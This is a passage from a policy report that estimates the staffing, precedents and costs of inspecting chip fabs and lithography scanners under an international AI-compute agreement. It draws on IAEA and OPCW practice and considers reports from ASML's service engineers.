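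A good record is also weaker evidence of future compliance between rivals. It shows that a government complied under past incentives, but a military crisis or a shortage of chips could quickly make cheating more attractive. And lighter checks leave an agency more dependent on equipment that the host can disconnect.

Iran shows how quickly cooperation can end. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks on its nuclear sites (IAEA, 2026). By June the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the nuclear material at the bombed sites, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record that the material had stayed where inspectors last saw it (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors then have to find and measure the material again. With scanners, returning inspectors could recount the machines, but they could not reconstruct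 what the machines had printed unless the logs survived.

Lighter checks could still work between rivals if they depended on each site's conduct and both sides faced the same rule. A fab might qualify for them after three years in which its logs matched its wafers and it answered every alarm on time. It would lose them automatically if it blocked a visit or let its data stop without explanation, so neither government would have to accuse the other first.

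In return for remote monitoring, the 100 sites with advanced scanners could get eight random visits a year instead of 12. This would save 1,600 person-days, or 19 percent of the total under the sampled and graded regime. On the earlier assumptions about unfinished wafers, the chance of catching 19 days of misuse on an immersion scanner would fall from 95 to 86 percent. Four visits would give a 62 percent chance, which would be too low for governments that distrust each other.

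The agency couldn't cut its staff by the full amount, because a political dispute would probably affect all of one country's fabs at once. If half the advanced sites lost their status together, restoring monthly visits would take 800 person-days a year, or the work of 20 to 32 inspectors.

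## Who could do the inspecting: new inspectors or the makers' engineers?

A compute agency would need its own inspectors to visit fabs and draw conclusions, but the scanner makers' field service engineers could supply much of the information. These engineers install, maintain and repair the machines in customers' fabs. Their reports might save 16 to 35 percent of the 8,273 person-days needed under the regime that combines random sampling with lighter treatment of legacy scanners. New American export controls could interrupt reports from Chinese fabs, where the agency would need them most.

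### How the IAEA finds and trains inspectors

The IAEA hires experienced professionals and trains them as inspectors. According to its job notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), applicants need a degree in a field such as physics, engineering or information analysis and at least five years of relevant experience, preferably nuclear, and the contract lasts 36 months. The agency advertised the posts in April 2025 and scheduled six months of training from March to August 2026, so the recruits would be ready about 16 months after the advertisement.

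The IAEA's introductory course for new inspectors took ten weeks in 2001 (IAEA) and three months in 2010 (IAEA). In 2001 it covered nuclear accounting, cameras, seals and measuring instruments, and a practice inspection at a reactor followed. New inspectors then went into the field with experienced colleagues and, within a year or two, took further courses, including some on more complicated plants. If that pattern still holds, an inspector on a single 36-month contract may be more than halfway through it before working at those plants alone.

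Short contracts are wasteful. Suppose a recruit does no inspections during six months of training and half the normal number in the following year. The agency loses a year of work, which is a third of a three-year contract but only a seventh of a seven-year one. The IAEA normally limits its professional staff to seven years.

The IAEA trains about 20 to 30 new inspectors a year. It seems to take them in as a single class, since IAEA notices for 2024 and 2025 each announced training starting in February or March.

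### What a scanner inspector would need to know

| Check | What the inspector must know | Suitable background |
|---|---|---|
| Is each declared scanner present? | Cleanroom rules, the main models and where to find their serial numbers | Any technical degree and a few weeks of training |
| Is it the machine the fab claims? | What each module looks like, and the speed and overlay each model can reach | Field service engineer |
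| Has anyone moved or altered it? | Seals, position sensors and upgrade records | Instrument technician |
| Does the fab use it as declared? | Exposure logs, wafer accounts and the layers of an AI chip | Process engineer, working with an auditor |
| Are there undeclared scanners? | Floor plans, power supply and cleanroom construction | Engineer who has built or run fabs |

Field service engineers and process engineers are the hardest to replace with general training. A process engineer designs the sequence of steps that turns a wafer into chips, and might be able to tell from a half-finished wafer what the fab is making. Assume that one of the 1.5 person-days in each full check needs a scanner specialist, and that every visit to the 100 sites with advanced scanners includes a process engineer for two days. The specialist work in the sampled and graded regime is then:

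1,782 checks × 1 + 1,200 visits × 2 = 4,182 person-days a year

That is about half the total. At 25 to 40 person-days per inspector, it would take 105 to 167 specialists. The other inspectors could be auditors, data analysts or general engineers, who are much easier to find.

### How many recruits a year

| | Baseline | Sampled and graded |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in the field | 740–1,150 | 210–330 |
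| Recruits a year to build the force in five years | 148–230 | 42–66 |
| Recruits a year afterwards, if inspectors stay seven years | 106–164 | 30–47 |
| Recruits a year afterwards, if they stay three years | 247–383 | 70–110 |

If inspectors served for seven years, the sampled regime would need slightly more recruits a year than the IAEA trains now. The baseline would need four to seven times as many, and a new agency would struggle to find enough experienced inspectors to accompany them.

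The agency would compete for specialists with ASML, which has about 10,000 customer support staff for roughly 6,100 scanners, or 1.6 per machine. If that ratio holds, ASML needs about 500 more people a year to support 300 new machines, before replacing anyone who leaves. The sampled regime would hire 15 to 24 specialists a year, less than 5 percent of ASML's 500. Under the same assumptions, the baseline would hire 44 to 71, or 9 to 14 percent. The chip industry could spare either number, but the agency would want people with five years' experience, whom their employers have only recently finished training and most want to keep.

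Pay is unlikely to be the main obstacle to hiring senior staff. In 2026 the IAEA advertised a senior inspector's post with a tax-free base salary starting at $103,165 and a cost-of-living adjustment of $53,749, or about $157,000 in total. Someone paying 30 percent tax would need to earn about $224,000 to match that. The agency also offers six weeks of leave, a rent subsidy and help with school fees. But the job involves travel and some weekend work, and the seven-year limit means that a specialist must eventually return to industry, perhaps to a company they have inspected. An agency would need to make inspectors wait before taking such jobs, and would probably have to pay them while they waited.

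Training scanner specialists would be easier. ASML (2025) expects its new centre in Phoenix, Arizona, to train more than 1,000 engineers a year, and the company has eight other centres. The total includes refresher courses for its own staff and lessons for customers, so an agency could pay to send its inspectors there instead of building a school. The agency would still have to teach them how a fab might cheat, because ASML has no reason to cover that in its courses.

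The mix of nationalities would be harder to get right. At the end of 2000, the IAEA had inspectors from 69 countries, and 38 percent of those in its inspection divisions came from developing countries. Scanner expertise is concentrated in places that make the machines or own many of them, including the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. Inspectors drawn only from these places would be mostly citizens of the rival parties, and governments can refuse individual inspectors. Since 1983 the IAEA has run a traineeship, now ten months long, for young professionals, particularly from countries with little or no nuclear industry. A similar scheme could start early, but its graduates would need years of fab experience before they could do specialist checks.

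### What the makers' engineers already see

ASML's *Customer Support* puts the company's support engineers at more than 10,000. In Arizona alone, hundreds of engineers are stationed inside customers' fabs.

ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the working day of one of its engineers, Edison Alameda, who supports EUV scanners in Chandler, Arizona. He starts at 7:00 by reading a report on the problems and repairs of the past 12 hours. He examines a machine's data remotely while engineers on site work on it, and he uses dashboards to track the equipment's health. He is also responsible for scheduled maintenance. Local staff solve about 95 percent of problems.

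This routine already produces most of what an agency would want in its register:

- Serial number and location: an engineer has to know which machine needs a part and where to send it. ASML stores spare parts near its customers and fills more than 99 percent of requests within 24 hours.
- Configuration: the company installs upgrades and offers a service for moving machines, so its records should list most changes.
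- Use: ASML's scanners produce a constant stream of data from more than 100,000 sensors and moving parts, and the company's software looks for machines that produce less than they could.
- Parts used: some parts of the light source wear out with use, so the rate of replacement is a rough check on the number of exposures a fab declares.

The makers' engineers would seldom know what a scanner had printed, because its health data look much the same whether the mask holds a phone processor or an AI chip. Inspectors would still have to examine half-finished wafers, compare exposures with wafer purchases and look for machines that no maker services.

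### What their reports would save

The estimate below assumes that ASML services all its 330 EUV and 1,600 immersion scanners and half of its 4,200 legacy machines, for a total of 4,030 scanners. It also assumes that reports from ASML's engineers replace the agency's full checks on these machines, and that inspectors join an engineer for one day at one machine in ten.

Baseline saving: 4,030 × 1.5 − 403 = about 5,640 person-days a year

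The sampled and graded regime has fewer checks to replace. Of its 1,782 full checks, about 1,125 would be on machines that ASML services.

Sampled saving: 1,125 × 1.5 − 403 = about 1,280 person-days a year

The reports might also justify fewer visits. The second row of the table assumes eight visits a year instead of 12 at each of the 100 advanced sites.

| Person-days saved | Baseline | Sampled and graded |
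|---|---|---|
| Fewer full checks | 5,640 (19%) | 1,280 (16%) |
| Fewer full checks and fewer visits | 7,240 (25%) | 2,880 (35%) |
| Value at the IAEA's full cost | €115–177 million | €26–71 million |

The cut in visits is the same one that remote monitoring might justify, so an agency could count it only once.

If each monthly report took ten minutes per machine, the engineers would spend only about 1,000 working days a year on them, the work of five people. An engineer could also confirm a machine's identity during scheduled maintenance, whereas an inspector's test exposure would interrupt production.

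The reports would also cover every serviced machine instead of a sample. With sampling, inspectors examine 665 of the 1,800 immersion scanners, which gives them a 37 percent chance of finding a single false entry and a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of five. If engineers reported only half the false entries they came across, those chances would be 50 percent and 97 percent, assuming each engineer decided independently whether to report. If the company or a government told all of them to keep quiet, the agency would learn nothing from the reports, and the joint visits would be its main way to notice.

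### The engineers' conflicts of interest

ASML would be reporting on its own customers. Its engineers depend on the customers' trust, and Alameda says his job includes being discreet about their information. The company also has a lot to lose in China, which it expects to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) quotes an estimate by ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, that a full ban on servicing there could cut total revenue by 14 to 15 percent. That would be about €4.7 billion based on 2025 revenue.

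A customer's power to retaliate against ASML depends on the machine. Chipmakers can buy EUV scanners only from ASML, so they couldn't credibly threaten to change supplier. They can also buy immersion machines from Nikon, and legacy machines from Nikon or Canon. ASML might also have reasons to report too much. A fab that buys second-hand machines or hires an independent repair firm can reduce ASML's service revenue, and a suspicious report could bring that fab unwelcome attention.

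The American aviation regulator lets aircraft makers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional investigation criticised conflicts of interest among the employees who did this work. Scanner engineers would have a simpler task, because they would report on a customer's machine and not certify their employer's product. Even so, the agency should ask them only for facts, such as a monthly parts list, and leave judgements about compliance to its own inspectors. The reports should take the same form for every scanner, so that sending one does not imply that the customer has done something wrong.

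International inspectors have legal immunity for their official work, but an engineer who lives near the fab and works there every day could be dismissed or arrested for reporting a violation. Automatic reports from the scanner or the parts system would reduce that risk, because the engineer would not have to decide what to include.

### Keeping engineers out

A fab controls who enters its cleanroom. Alameda has to ask the customer for extra time on a machine and justify the request. ASML also trains customers' engineers to maintain its scanners, so a fab could do more of the work itself and leave ASML with an incomplete record.

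Excluding the maker entirely would eventually hurt a fab's production. According to the American Enterprise Institute, immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. IO+ reports that without ASML's support, Chinese fabs would produce fewer good chips within 12 to 18 months. That prospect would do little to deter a short campaign, because one misused immersion scanner could expose enough wafers for 10,000 AI chips in 8 to 19 days. The agency would therefore need to treat a gap in the reports as a reason to visit. At a fab with resident engineers, it could limit gaps to a few days.

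Many scanners have no engineer from their maker regularly on site. On the assumptions above, ASML's reports would cover only about 40 percent of the world's scanners. Nikon and Canon could report on theirs, but the fab's own staff or an independent repair firm may service old machines. This gap matters less for AI chips, because ASML made about 1,930 of the 2,130 EUV and immersion scanners, or 91 percent of the machines that can print an AI chip's critical layers. The most serious gap is Chinese-built immersion scanners, whose makers might report only to their own government.

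### Export controls on servicing

Governments may also see the engineers as agents of the maker's home country. Restrictions on ASML's business in China have mainly concerned sales. The Netherlands has blocked EUV scanners, introduced licence requirements for the NXT:2000 series and more capable immersion scanners in 2023, and extended them to the older 1970i and 1980i models in September 2024, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters.

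An American bill, the MATCH Act, would go further. As introduced in April 2026, it gave allies 150 days to adopt matching controls or face American enforcement against foreign machines that contain US technology. The bill would cover all of ASML's immersion scanners, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the original version would also have ended maintenance, software updates and spare parts for machines already in China. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, objecting that it would impose American rules on Dutch trade.

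In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They softened the servicing ban to a requirement that companies get American permission to service restricted machines. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives the allies' deadline as eight months.

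Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China has at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The estimate probably leaves out most dry scanners. If all 340 are immersion machines and ASML could not service them, its reports would cover 75 percent of the world's EUV and immersion scanners instead of 91 percent. The agency's own inspectors would need 510 person-days a year to fully check each of the 340 machines once.

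Keeping the records accurate would be harder. A lithography specialist who writes under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that if ASML stopped servicing the machines, a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, would probably take them over, and could hire ASML's local staff and take the scanners apart. After a few years of local modifications and parts from other makers, inspectors could no longer use the maker's build record to determine what a machine could do.

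Export controls therefore conflict with verification. The American Enterprise Institute wants to end servicing because maintenance keeps China's advanced production running, but the engineers who do that maintenance are also the outsiders best placed to observe the production. A permit system could reconcile the two aims if each permit required the engineer to send service data to the agency. China would then have grounds to call the engineers American informants. China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so a reporting duty imposed by Washington could put ASML in breach of Chinese law.

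A reporting duty written into the treaty and each member's law would avoid both problems. China and the United States would each require every maker working on its territory, foreign or domestic, to report to the agency. Fabs that complied could continue to have their scanners serviced, which would give Chinese fabs a reason to let the engineers in.

### Making the reports credible

Random joint visits are the most useful check on the engineers' reports. The agency would pick machines at random, and an inspector would join the engineer unannounced and compare the machine with its last report. If 22 of the 4,030 machines had false reports, 403 visits would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the 22. The main weakness is that the visits would probably miss the false reports if there were only one or two.

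The IAEA's work with regional and national inspectorates is a partial precedent for sharing inspections with the makers' engineers. The IAEA and the European Commission developed data-review software, which the IAEA approved for more than 20 additional facilities between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Sharing the work with Euratom was expected to halve the IAEA's effort in Euratom's member states, but shared equipment at Rokkasho needed expensive protection against tampering. These partners were public authorities with no sales to lose, so an agency should check scanner makers more often than the IAEA checks its partners.

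Penalties have a closer precedent in banking. Banks in many countries must report suspicious transactions by their customers, and American authorities have fined banks heavily for failing to do so. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion in 2012, and TD Bank about $3 billion in 2024. The fines made banks spend heavily on compliance, but HSBC's did not prevent the TD Bank case. To protect themselves, American financial firms also file more than four million reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. A scanner maker would send fewer unhelpful reports if it had to supply a fixed set of data instead of its suspicions. The agency could then penalise late or false data without having to prove that an engineer should have guessed what a customer was doing.

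Accredited third parties could check machines that makers don't service, but their accuracy may depend on who chooses and pays them. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied private auditors who measured factory pollution. The factories had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had independent teams repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and those factories cut their pollution. An agency could use the same rules for independent repair firms, but few companies can service an immersion scanner, so there might not be enough auditors for random assignment to make much difference.

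Rotation would limit the loyalty that builds up when an engineer works with the same customer for years. The IAEA's seven-year limit is the nearest precedent, though there is little evidence of how it affects inspectors' honesty. The agency has about 275 inspectors and would need 39 recruits a year if everyone left after seven years. It trains 20 to 30 a year, so many inspectors probably stay longer, unless the training figure is out of date. Frequent rotation would deprive fabs of some of the local knowledge that lets engineers solve most problems on site. A maker could instead leave its engineers where they are and rotate the few people who compile and sign the reports.

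## What do chemical-weapons inspections show about covering thousands of commercial sites?

An inspectorate can cover thousands of commercial sites with few inspectors if it visits most sites only once in several decades. Chemical-weapons inspectors cover 5,072 industrial sites this way, using about 2,200 inspector-days a year. At their rates, the world's 300 or so fabs would need about 500 inspector-days a year, less than 2 percent of the 29,400 person-days in the baseline built from enrichment practice. But a fab that misused one immersion scanner could make about a million working AI chips in the average time between visits.

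The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which carries out the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention for its 193 member states. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023, and most OPCW inspections now take place at ordinary chemical companies. By the end of August 2025 the organisation had made 4,891 of these company visits in more than 80 countries, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). China received its 500th in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, so inspections of private factories there are not new.

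### Three schedules and everything else

Governments collect figures from their companies and send them to the OPCW every year. They report past activity within 90 days of the year's end, and planned work with the most sensitive chemicals before the year begins (UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* sets out the timetable). The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

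- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. A few laboratories make small amounts for research or for testing protective equipment.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could go into weapons and have some legitimate uses, but which companies don't make in large commercial quantities.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that could go into weapons but which industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics.

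Most sites are in none of these groups. The OPCW calls them "other chemical production facilities", and they make unlisted organic chemicals on a large enough scale that they might be able to make weapons ingredients.

In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) gives the number of sites and inspector-days for each class. The intervals and costs in the table were calculated for this report from those figures.

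| Class | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average years between visits | Inspector-days per visit | Cost per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 | 21 | €196,000 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 | 18 | €169,000 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 | 10 | €92,000 |
| Other plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 | 8 | €78,000 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 25 | 11 | €105,000 |

Teams of about four inspectors are a fair guess, though the annual report doesn't break inspector-days down into team size and length of stay. The treaty limits a visit to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or other plant, unless both sides agree to more. A typical Schedule 2 visit takes 18 inspector-days, which would be four or five inspectors working for four days. A typical visit to one of the other plants takes 8, which would be four inspectors working for two days.

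All OPCW field work in 2024, including work on old weapons and the investigations in Syria, took 3,530 inspector-days. If each inspector worked 25 to 40 of those days a year, as at the IAEA, that would take 90 to 140 inspectors. OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) lists another 71 posts in the separate verification division, which processes declarations and plans inspections. Eight of those posts are on the team that investigates who carried out chemical attacks in Syria.

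### What a visit costs

The OPCW's budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for all verification (OPCW 2025). Dividing the verification money by the 3,530 inspector-days of 2024 gives about €9,400 a day, the rate used for the costs in the table. The IAEA spends about €12,200 per calendar day in the field. Dividing the OPCW's entire budget, including training courses and administration, by the same inspector-days gives an upper limit of €23,500 a day, or €261,000 for the average visit.

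An additional inspection costs much less than the average one. The budget covers 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, and the verification chapter grows by €963,000. That is about €31,000 for each additional inspection, less than a third of the average, although other verification costs may have changed too. The difference may be partly because inspectors visit several plants on one trip. They made 54 such combined trips in 2024, 42 of them within a single country.

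### The same rates at the world's fabs

Inspectors could treat fabs with EUV scanners as the OPCW treats Schedule 1 sites, fabs with immersion scanners but no EUV as it treats Schedule 2 plants, and legacy fabs as it treats the large class of remaining sites.

| Kind of fab | Sites | Visits a year | Inspector-days a year | Baseline person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has EUV scanners | 25 | 10 | 204 | 4,950 |
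| Has immersion scanners but no EUV | 75 | 14 | 247 | 9,225 |
| Has only legacy scanners | 200 | 6 | 51 | 15,225 |
| Total | 300 | 30 | about 500 | 29,400 |

The yearly cost would be about €5 million at the OPCW's rate, or €10 million to €12 million at the IAEA's full cost per person-day, compared with €600 million to €720 million for the baseline. The classes match only loosely, because a Schedule 1 site is often a small laboratory and an EUV fab is one of the largest factories in the world. Doubling every figure in the table would still leave the cost far below the baseline.

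The baseline is 58 times larger for two reasons. First, it gives each fab 12 visits a year and a full check of every machine. One OPCW-style visit to every fab each year would take about 3,500 inspector-days, which is an eighth of the baseline and roughly as many as the OPCW used for everything in 2024. Second, visiting each fab once every ten years on average, instead of every year, divides the total by a further seven.

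The OPCW can work this way because its inspectors mostly confirm that a plant is not making listed chemicals. An ordinary chemical plant, unlike an enrichment plant, has no material account to balance. The inspectors tour the site, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of production of listed chemicals. Under the treaty, inspectors at Schedule 2 plants also verify how much the plant has made and that none of it went to a forbidden use. Those visits take more than twice as many inspector-days as visits to ordinary plants.

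The lighter kind of visit suits a legacy fab, where inspectors mainly need to check whether someone has installed an advanced scanner, but not a fab with immersion scanners, which could make forbidden chips on machines it is allowed to own. At the OPCW's rate for Schedule 2 sites, inspectors would come every five and a half years on average, and a single misused scanner could make at least a million working AI chips in that time. If the misuse lasted 19 days and the wafers stayed in the fab for another 60, inspectors would have a 4 percent chance of visiting while the evidence was there, compared with 95 percent if they made 12 random visits a year.

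Even that 4 percent holds only if the visit is a surprise. The treaty gives Schedule 3 and other plants at least five days' notice, and in 2024 the member states discussed lengthening the notice period. A chip plant could move some wafers in less than five days.

The sampled and graded regime includes yearly visits to legacy fabs, but these could be less frequent. One OPCW-style visit every five years would take about 330 inspector-days instead of 1,980, cutting the regime's total by a fifth. But an immersion scanner hidden just after a visit could expose enough wafers for about 950,000 working chips before the next one. Yearly visits are still worth the extra inspector-days, although a government that trusted its neighbours might decide otherwise.

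### What the inspections have found

Most of the problems that OPCW inspectors find at industrial sites are errors or gaps in paperwork. In 2024 they recorded no "uncertainties" at any of the 200 sites they inspected. Eleven visits raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Three of the plants they visited should not have been on the list and were there because of mistakes in their declarations.

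A year in which inspectors find no violations is stronger evidence against widespread cheating than against cheating at a few plants. If 44 of the 4,441 other plants were making weapons chemicals, and inspectors always recognised it, 137 random visits would have a 75 percent chance of including at least one of them. With five such plants, the chance would be under 15 percent. Inspectors also don't always have the means to recognise weapons production. They took and analysed samples on only six of the 200 visits, down from 11 in 2015.

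The OPCW also compares what exporting and importing countries declare, much as a compute agency would compare a fab's register with the makers' sales records. For 2023, countries declared 807 shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were large enough to count, and 567 of them, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies. Late paperwork and differences in counting probably explain most of these. Scanners have serial numbers, so their records should match more often, but if a tenth of the roughly 500 machines sold each year produced a mismatch, there would still be about 50 cases a year to resolve.

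The worst known violation came from a member state's own weapons programme, and visits to declared companies could not have exposed it. Syria joined in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of everything it had declared by January 2016. After questions from the OPCW, Syria amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and six chemical agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised were still open.

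For such cases the treaty provides challenge inspections, which any member can request at any site in another member state. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. No government has requested one in 28 years. Baker's plan for finding secret fabs relies partly on the same tool, so it may fall short if governments are no quicker to accuse each other over chips.

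### Are the visits too rare?

The OPCW has always inspected only a small share of the plants in its largest class each year. The statistician Sengupta (2018) notes that it inspected 521 of the more than 4,560 sites in this class between April 2000 and December 2007. At that pace, one round would have taken 68 years. The interval is now 32 years, but the total number of industry inspections has fallen, from 241 a year between 2015 and 2019 to about 80 in each of the first two pandemic years and 200 in 2024.

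Several governments want the OPCW to return to 241 inspections a year. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation regretted that the plan for 2026 had only 210 and urged the organisation to carry out all 241 in 2027. A month earlier, it had argued that 241 would require no increase in the budget, and the low cost of an additional visit supports that argument. Britain also backed a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). China said it still had concerns about the number but did not say whether it wanted more visits or fewer (Chinese delegation to the OPCW, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题10(e)“2026-2027双年度项目和预算”下所作的发言*).

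The figure of 241 for 2027 was provisional. The Council adopted a new draft budget for that year on 7 October 2026, according to the catalogue in Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

Restoring the old number would shorten the average interval for the large class to 25 years if every additional visit went there, but it would hardly change the incentives. A plant with a 3 percent chance of a visit in any year is deterred only if it would lose more than 31 times what it hopes to gain if caught. The treaty also caps the combined visits to Schedule 3 and other plants at 20 a year in any one country. In a country with 1,000 such sites, inspectors could visit each one every 50 years at best. A similar cap in an agreement on chips would mostly protect the countries with the most fabs.

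The OPCW responds to the complaint that its inspections are rare by targeting them better, so that it visits the plants of greatest concern more often than the average frequency suggests.

### Which plants matter most

Member states have disagreed for years about how to choose which sites to inspect. At first the OPCW drew a country, giving each the same chance whatever the size of its industry, and then drew a plant within it (OPCW). With today's 80 countries and 137 inspections a year, that rule would give each country an average of 1.7 inspections a year. Each plant in a country with two would be inspected almost every year, while each plant in a country with 400 would be inspected less than once every 230 years.

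In 2008 the OPCW began to draw plants for inspection in a single step. It gives each plant a relevance score based on what it makes and how. The main concern is plants that make compounds of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas (Sengupta). Since 2012 the OPCW has also split each country's uninspected plants into thirds by score (OPCW, 2022). The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. In 2021 the median scores in the three pools were 47, 9 and 1. Plants that inspectors have already visited go into pool D, which receives 20 percent of the visits (OPCW).

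When the OPCW (2011) designed the method, its simulations suggested taking 85 percent of the plants from pool A, 10 percent from B and 5 percent from C. If that split applies to the 80 percent of visits that go to new plants, pool A gets 68 percent of all visits, close to the "roughly 70%" that the OPCW reports.

How long a plant would wait for an inspection depends on how many plants have never had one. If there are 2,400, which is only a guess, the average wait would be about nine years in pool A, 73 years in pool B and 146 years in pool C. A plant that has had its first inspection would wait about 75 years for the second. Its managers could work this out, and a company planning to cheat would do well to wait until after the first inspection.

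Some of the strongest criticism of this selection method comes from the OPCW's own staff. The OPCW (2021) reported that a plant's score has little influence on its chance of selection within its pool, and that the calculation should be improved to target the most relevant plants. Data for 2020 to 2022 showed that the score still made no significant difference within pool A (OPCW, 2023). A plant at the top of pool A, with equipment well suited to making nerve agents, is thus about as likely to be inspected as one that only just qualified for the pool.

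The argument for the method is that it treats countries evenly. The OPCW (2014) reported that countries with 55 to 150 plants had received two to seven inspections a year, and that those with similar numbers of plants had received similar numbers of visits. Governments accept a draw like this more easily than a list of suspects, and a compute agency would face the same pressure to treat countries evenly.

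An agency inspecting scanners should not copy the chemical-weapons rule of ranking sites within each country and putting the top third in pool A, though. In a country with 30 fabs, 20 of them with advanced scanners, ten of the advanced fabs would go into pool A and the other ten into pool B. In a country with only legacy fabs, a third would still go into pool A. If the pools were the same size, each of those legacy fabs would be eight and a half times as likely to be visited as an advanced fab in pool B. The agency could avoid this by ranking all the world's fabs on one list, by what their scanners can print. It could still publish the rule so that each country could check its own share of the visits.

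## What would inspections cost the fabs?

The sampled and graded regime would cost fabs roughly €56 million a year if inspectors did their detailed checks during planned maintenance. If they stopped machines that were in production instead, the loss would be about €290 million, more than the €170–200 million that the compute agency would spend. Both totals are new calculations and depend on assumed wafer prices. Neither includes the cost of a leaked production recipe. A leak could cost more than all the other losses and help a state make the chips that the agreement limits.

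### Getting into the cleanroom

A fab makes its chips in a cleanroom, where the air has almost no dust. Fans push air through fine filters in the ceiling and down through a perforated floor. The pressure inside is slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out rather than in. In a room of ISO class 5, a common grade, a cubic metre of air holds at most 3,520 particles half a micrometre across or larger. Ordinary room air can hold ten thousand times as many. A half-micrometre particle is about 25 times as wide as the finest lines on a 7-nanometre chip.

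People are one of the main sources of particles in a fab. By a commonly quoted estimate, a person sheds about 100,000 a minute standing still and millions walking. Visitors therefore put on a hair cover, mask, gloves, hooded overall and boots, and often pass through a booth where air jets blow off loose dust. Fabs ban make-up and ordinary paper, which sheds fibres, and they usually ban phones too. Inspectors would have to wipe down their seal readers and cameras, and the fab's security staff would want to examine anything that can record.

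In modern fabs, wafers travel between machines in sealed pods, so an inspector in the aisle does them little harm. The danger comes when someone opens a scanner, because very little material can cause trouble. ASML's *Strengthening our customers' trust*, a staff article from about 2022, reports that engineers at one TSMC fab were spending more than 300 hours a month cleaning out tiny fibres that wafers, not visitors, had left in the part of the immersion scanners that holds the water.

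If getting in and out takes half an hour and inspectors enter twice a day, they lose one hour of an eight-hour day. Adding this time, which the earlier estimates left out, would raise the sampled and graded total of 8,273 person-days by up to 14 percent, or about 1,180 person-days. Fabs would also have to supply escorts. At two staff days for each inspector day and €600 per staff day, escorts would cost the industry about €10 million a year.

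### Which checks stop a scanner

| Check | Does the scanner keep working? | What the fab loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the serial number, examine seals and sensors | Yes | Escorts' time |
| Copy the exposure log | Yes, through a separate data connection | Escorts' time |
| Walk the site against its floor plan | Yes | Escorts' time |
| Examine a half-finished wafer | Yes | The wafer, if it leaves the cleanroom |
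| Compare modules behind the covers | No | Up to half a day of production |
| Watch a test exposure | No | Perhaps an hour of production |

Most of a routine visit would therefore cost the fab little. If inspectors took one wafer on each monthly visit to the 100 advanced sites, the fabs would lose wafers worth about €12 million a year, assuming a wafer is worth €15,000 at a site with EUV scanners and €8,000 at the others.

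Stopping a whole fab, as large nuclear facilities usually stop for their yearly stocktaking, would be far more expensive. A campus that starts 150,000 wafers a month, at €8,000 each, would lose €280 million in a seven-day shutdown. Inspectors can count scanners while the machines are running, so an agency would have no reason to ask for a shutdown.

The expensive part of each full check is the half-day at the machine. The calculations below assume the worst case, in which production stops for all four hours.

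### What a stopped hour costs

ASML says that a stopped machine can cost a customer "thousands of euros per minute". At €2,000 a minute, an hour costs €120,000. Other published hourly figures are similar, but they are not fully independent. *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy* (Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) gives an average of €72,000, but two of its four authors work for ASML and the figure comes from a 2014 company document. *Condition-Based Production for Stochastically Deteriorating Systems* (2023) gives the same €72,000 as a maximum. *Plans for the perfect pit stop*, an article in Eindhoven University's magazine, Cursor, puts the cost at €100,000. *Optimal Design of Lines Replaceable Units* (2023) gives about $100,000 for the chip industry, based on a source from 2000.

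These published figures can't apply to every scanner. The chip industry's sales were roughly €700 billion in 2025, which is about €8,000 per scanner-hour when spread over 10,000 scanners and all 8,760 hours of the year. The figures must be for a scanner that is delaying an expensive production line.

The table gives the estimated cost for each class, using the earlier assumptions about speed and exposures. It counts the full price of every wafer the fab fails to make, which overstates the loss because the fab saves the materials those wafers would have used.

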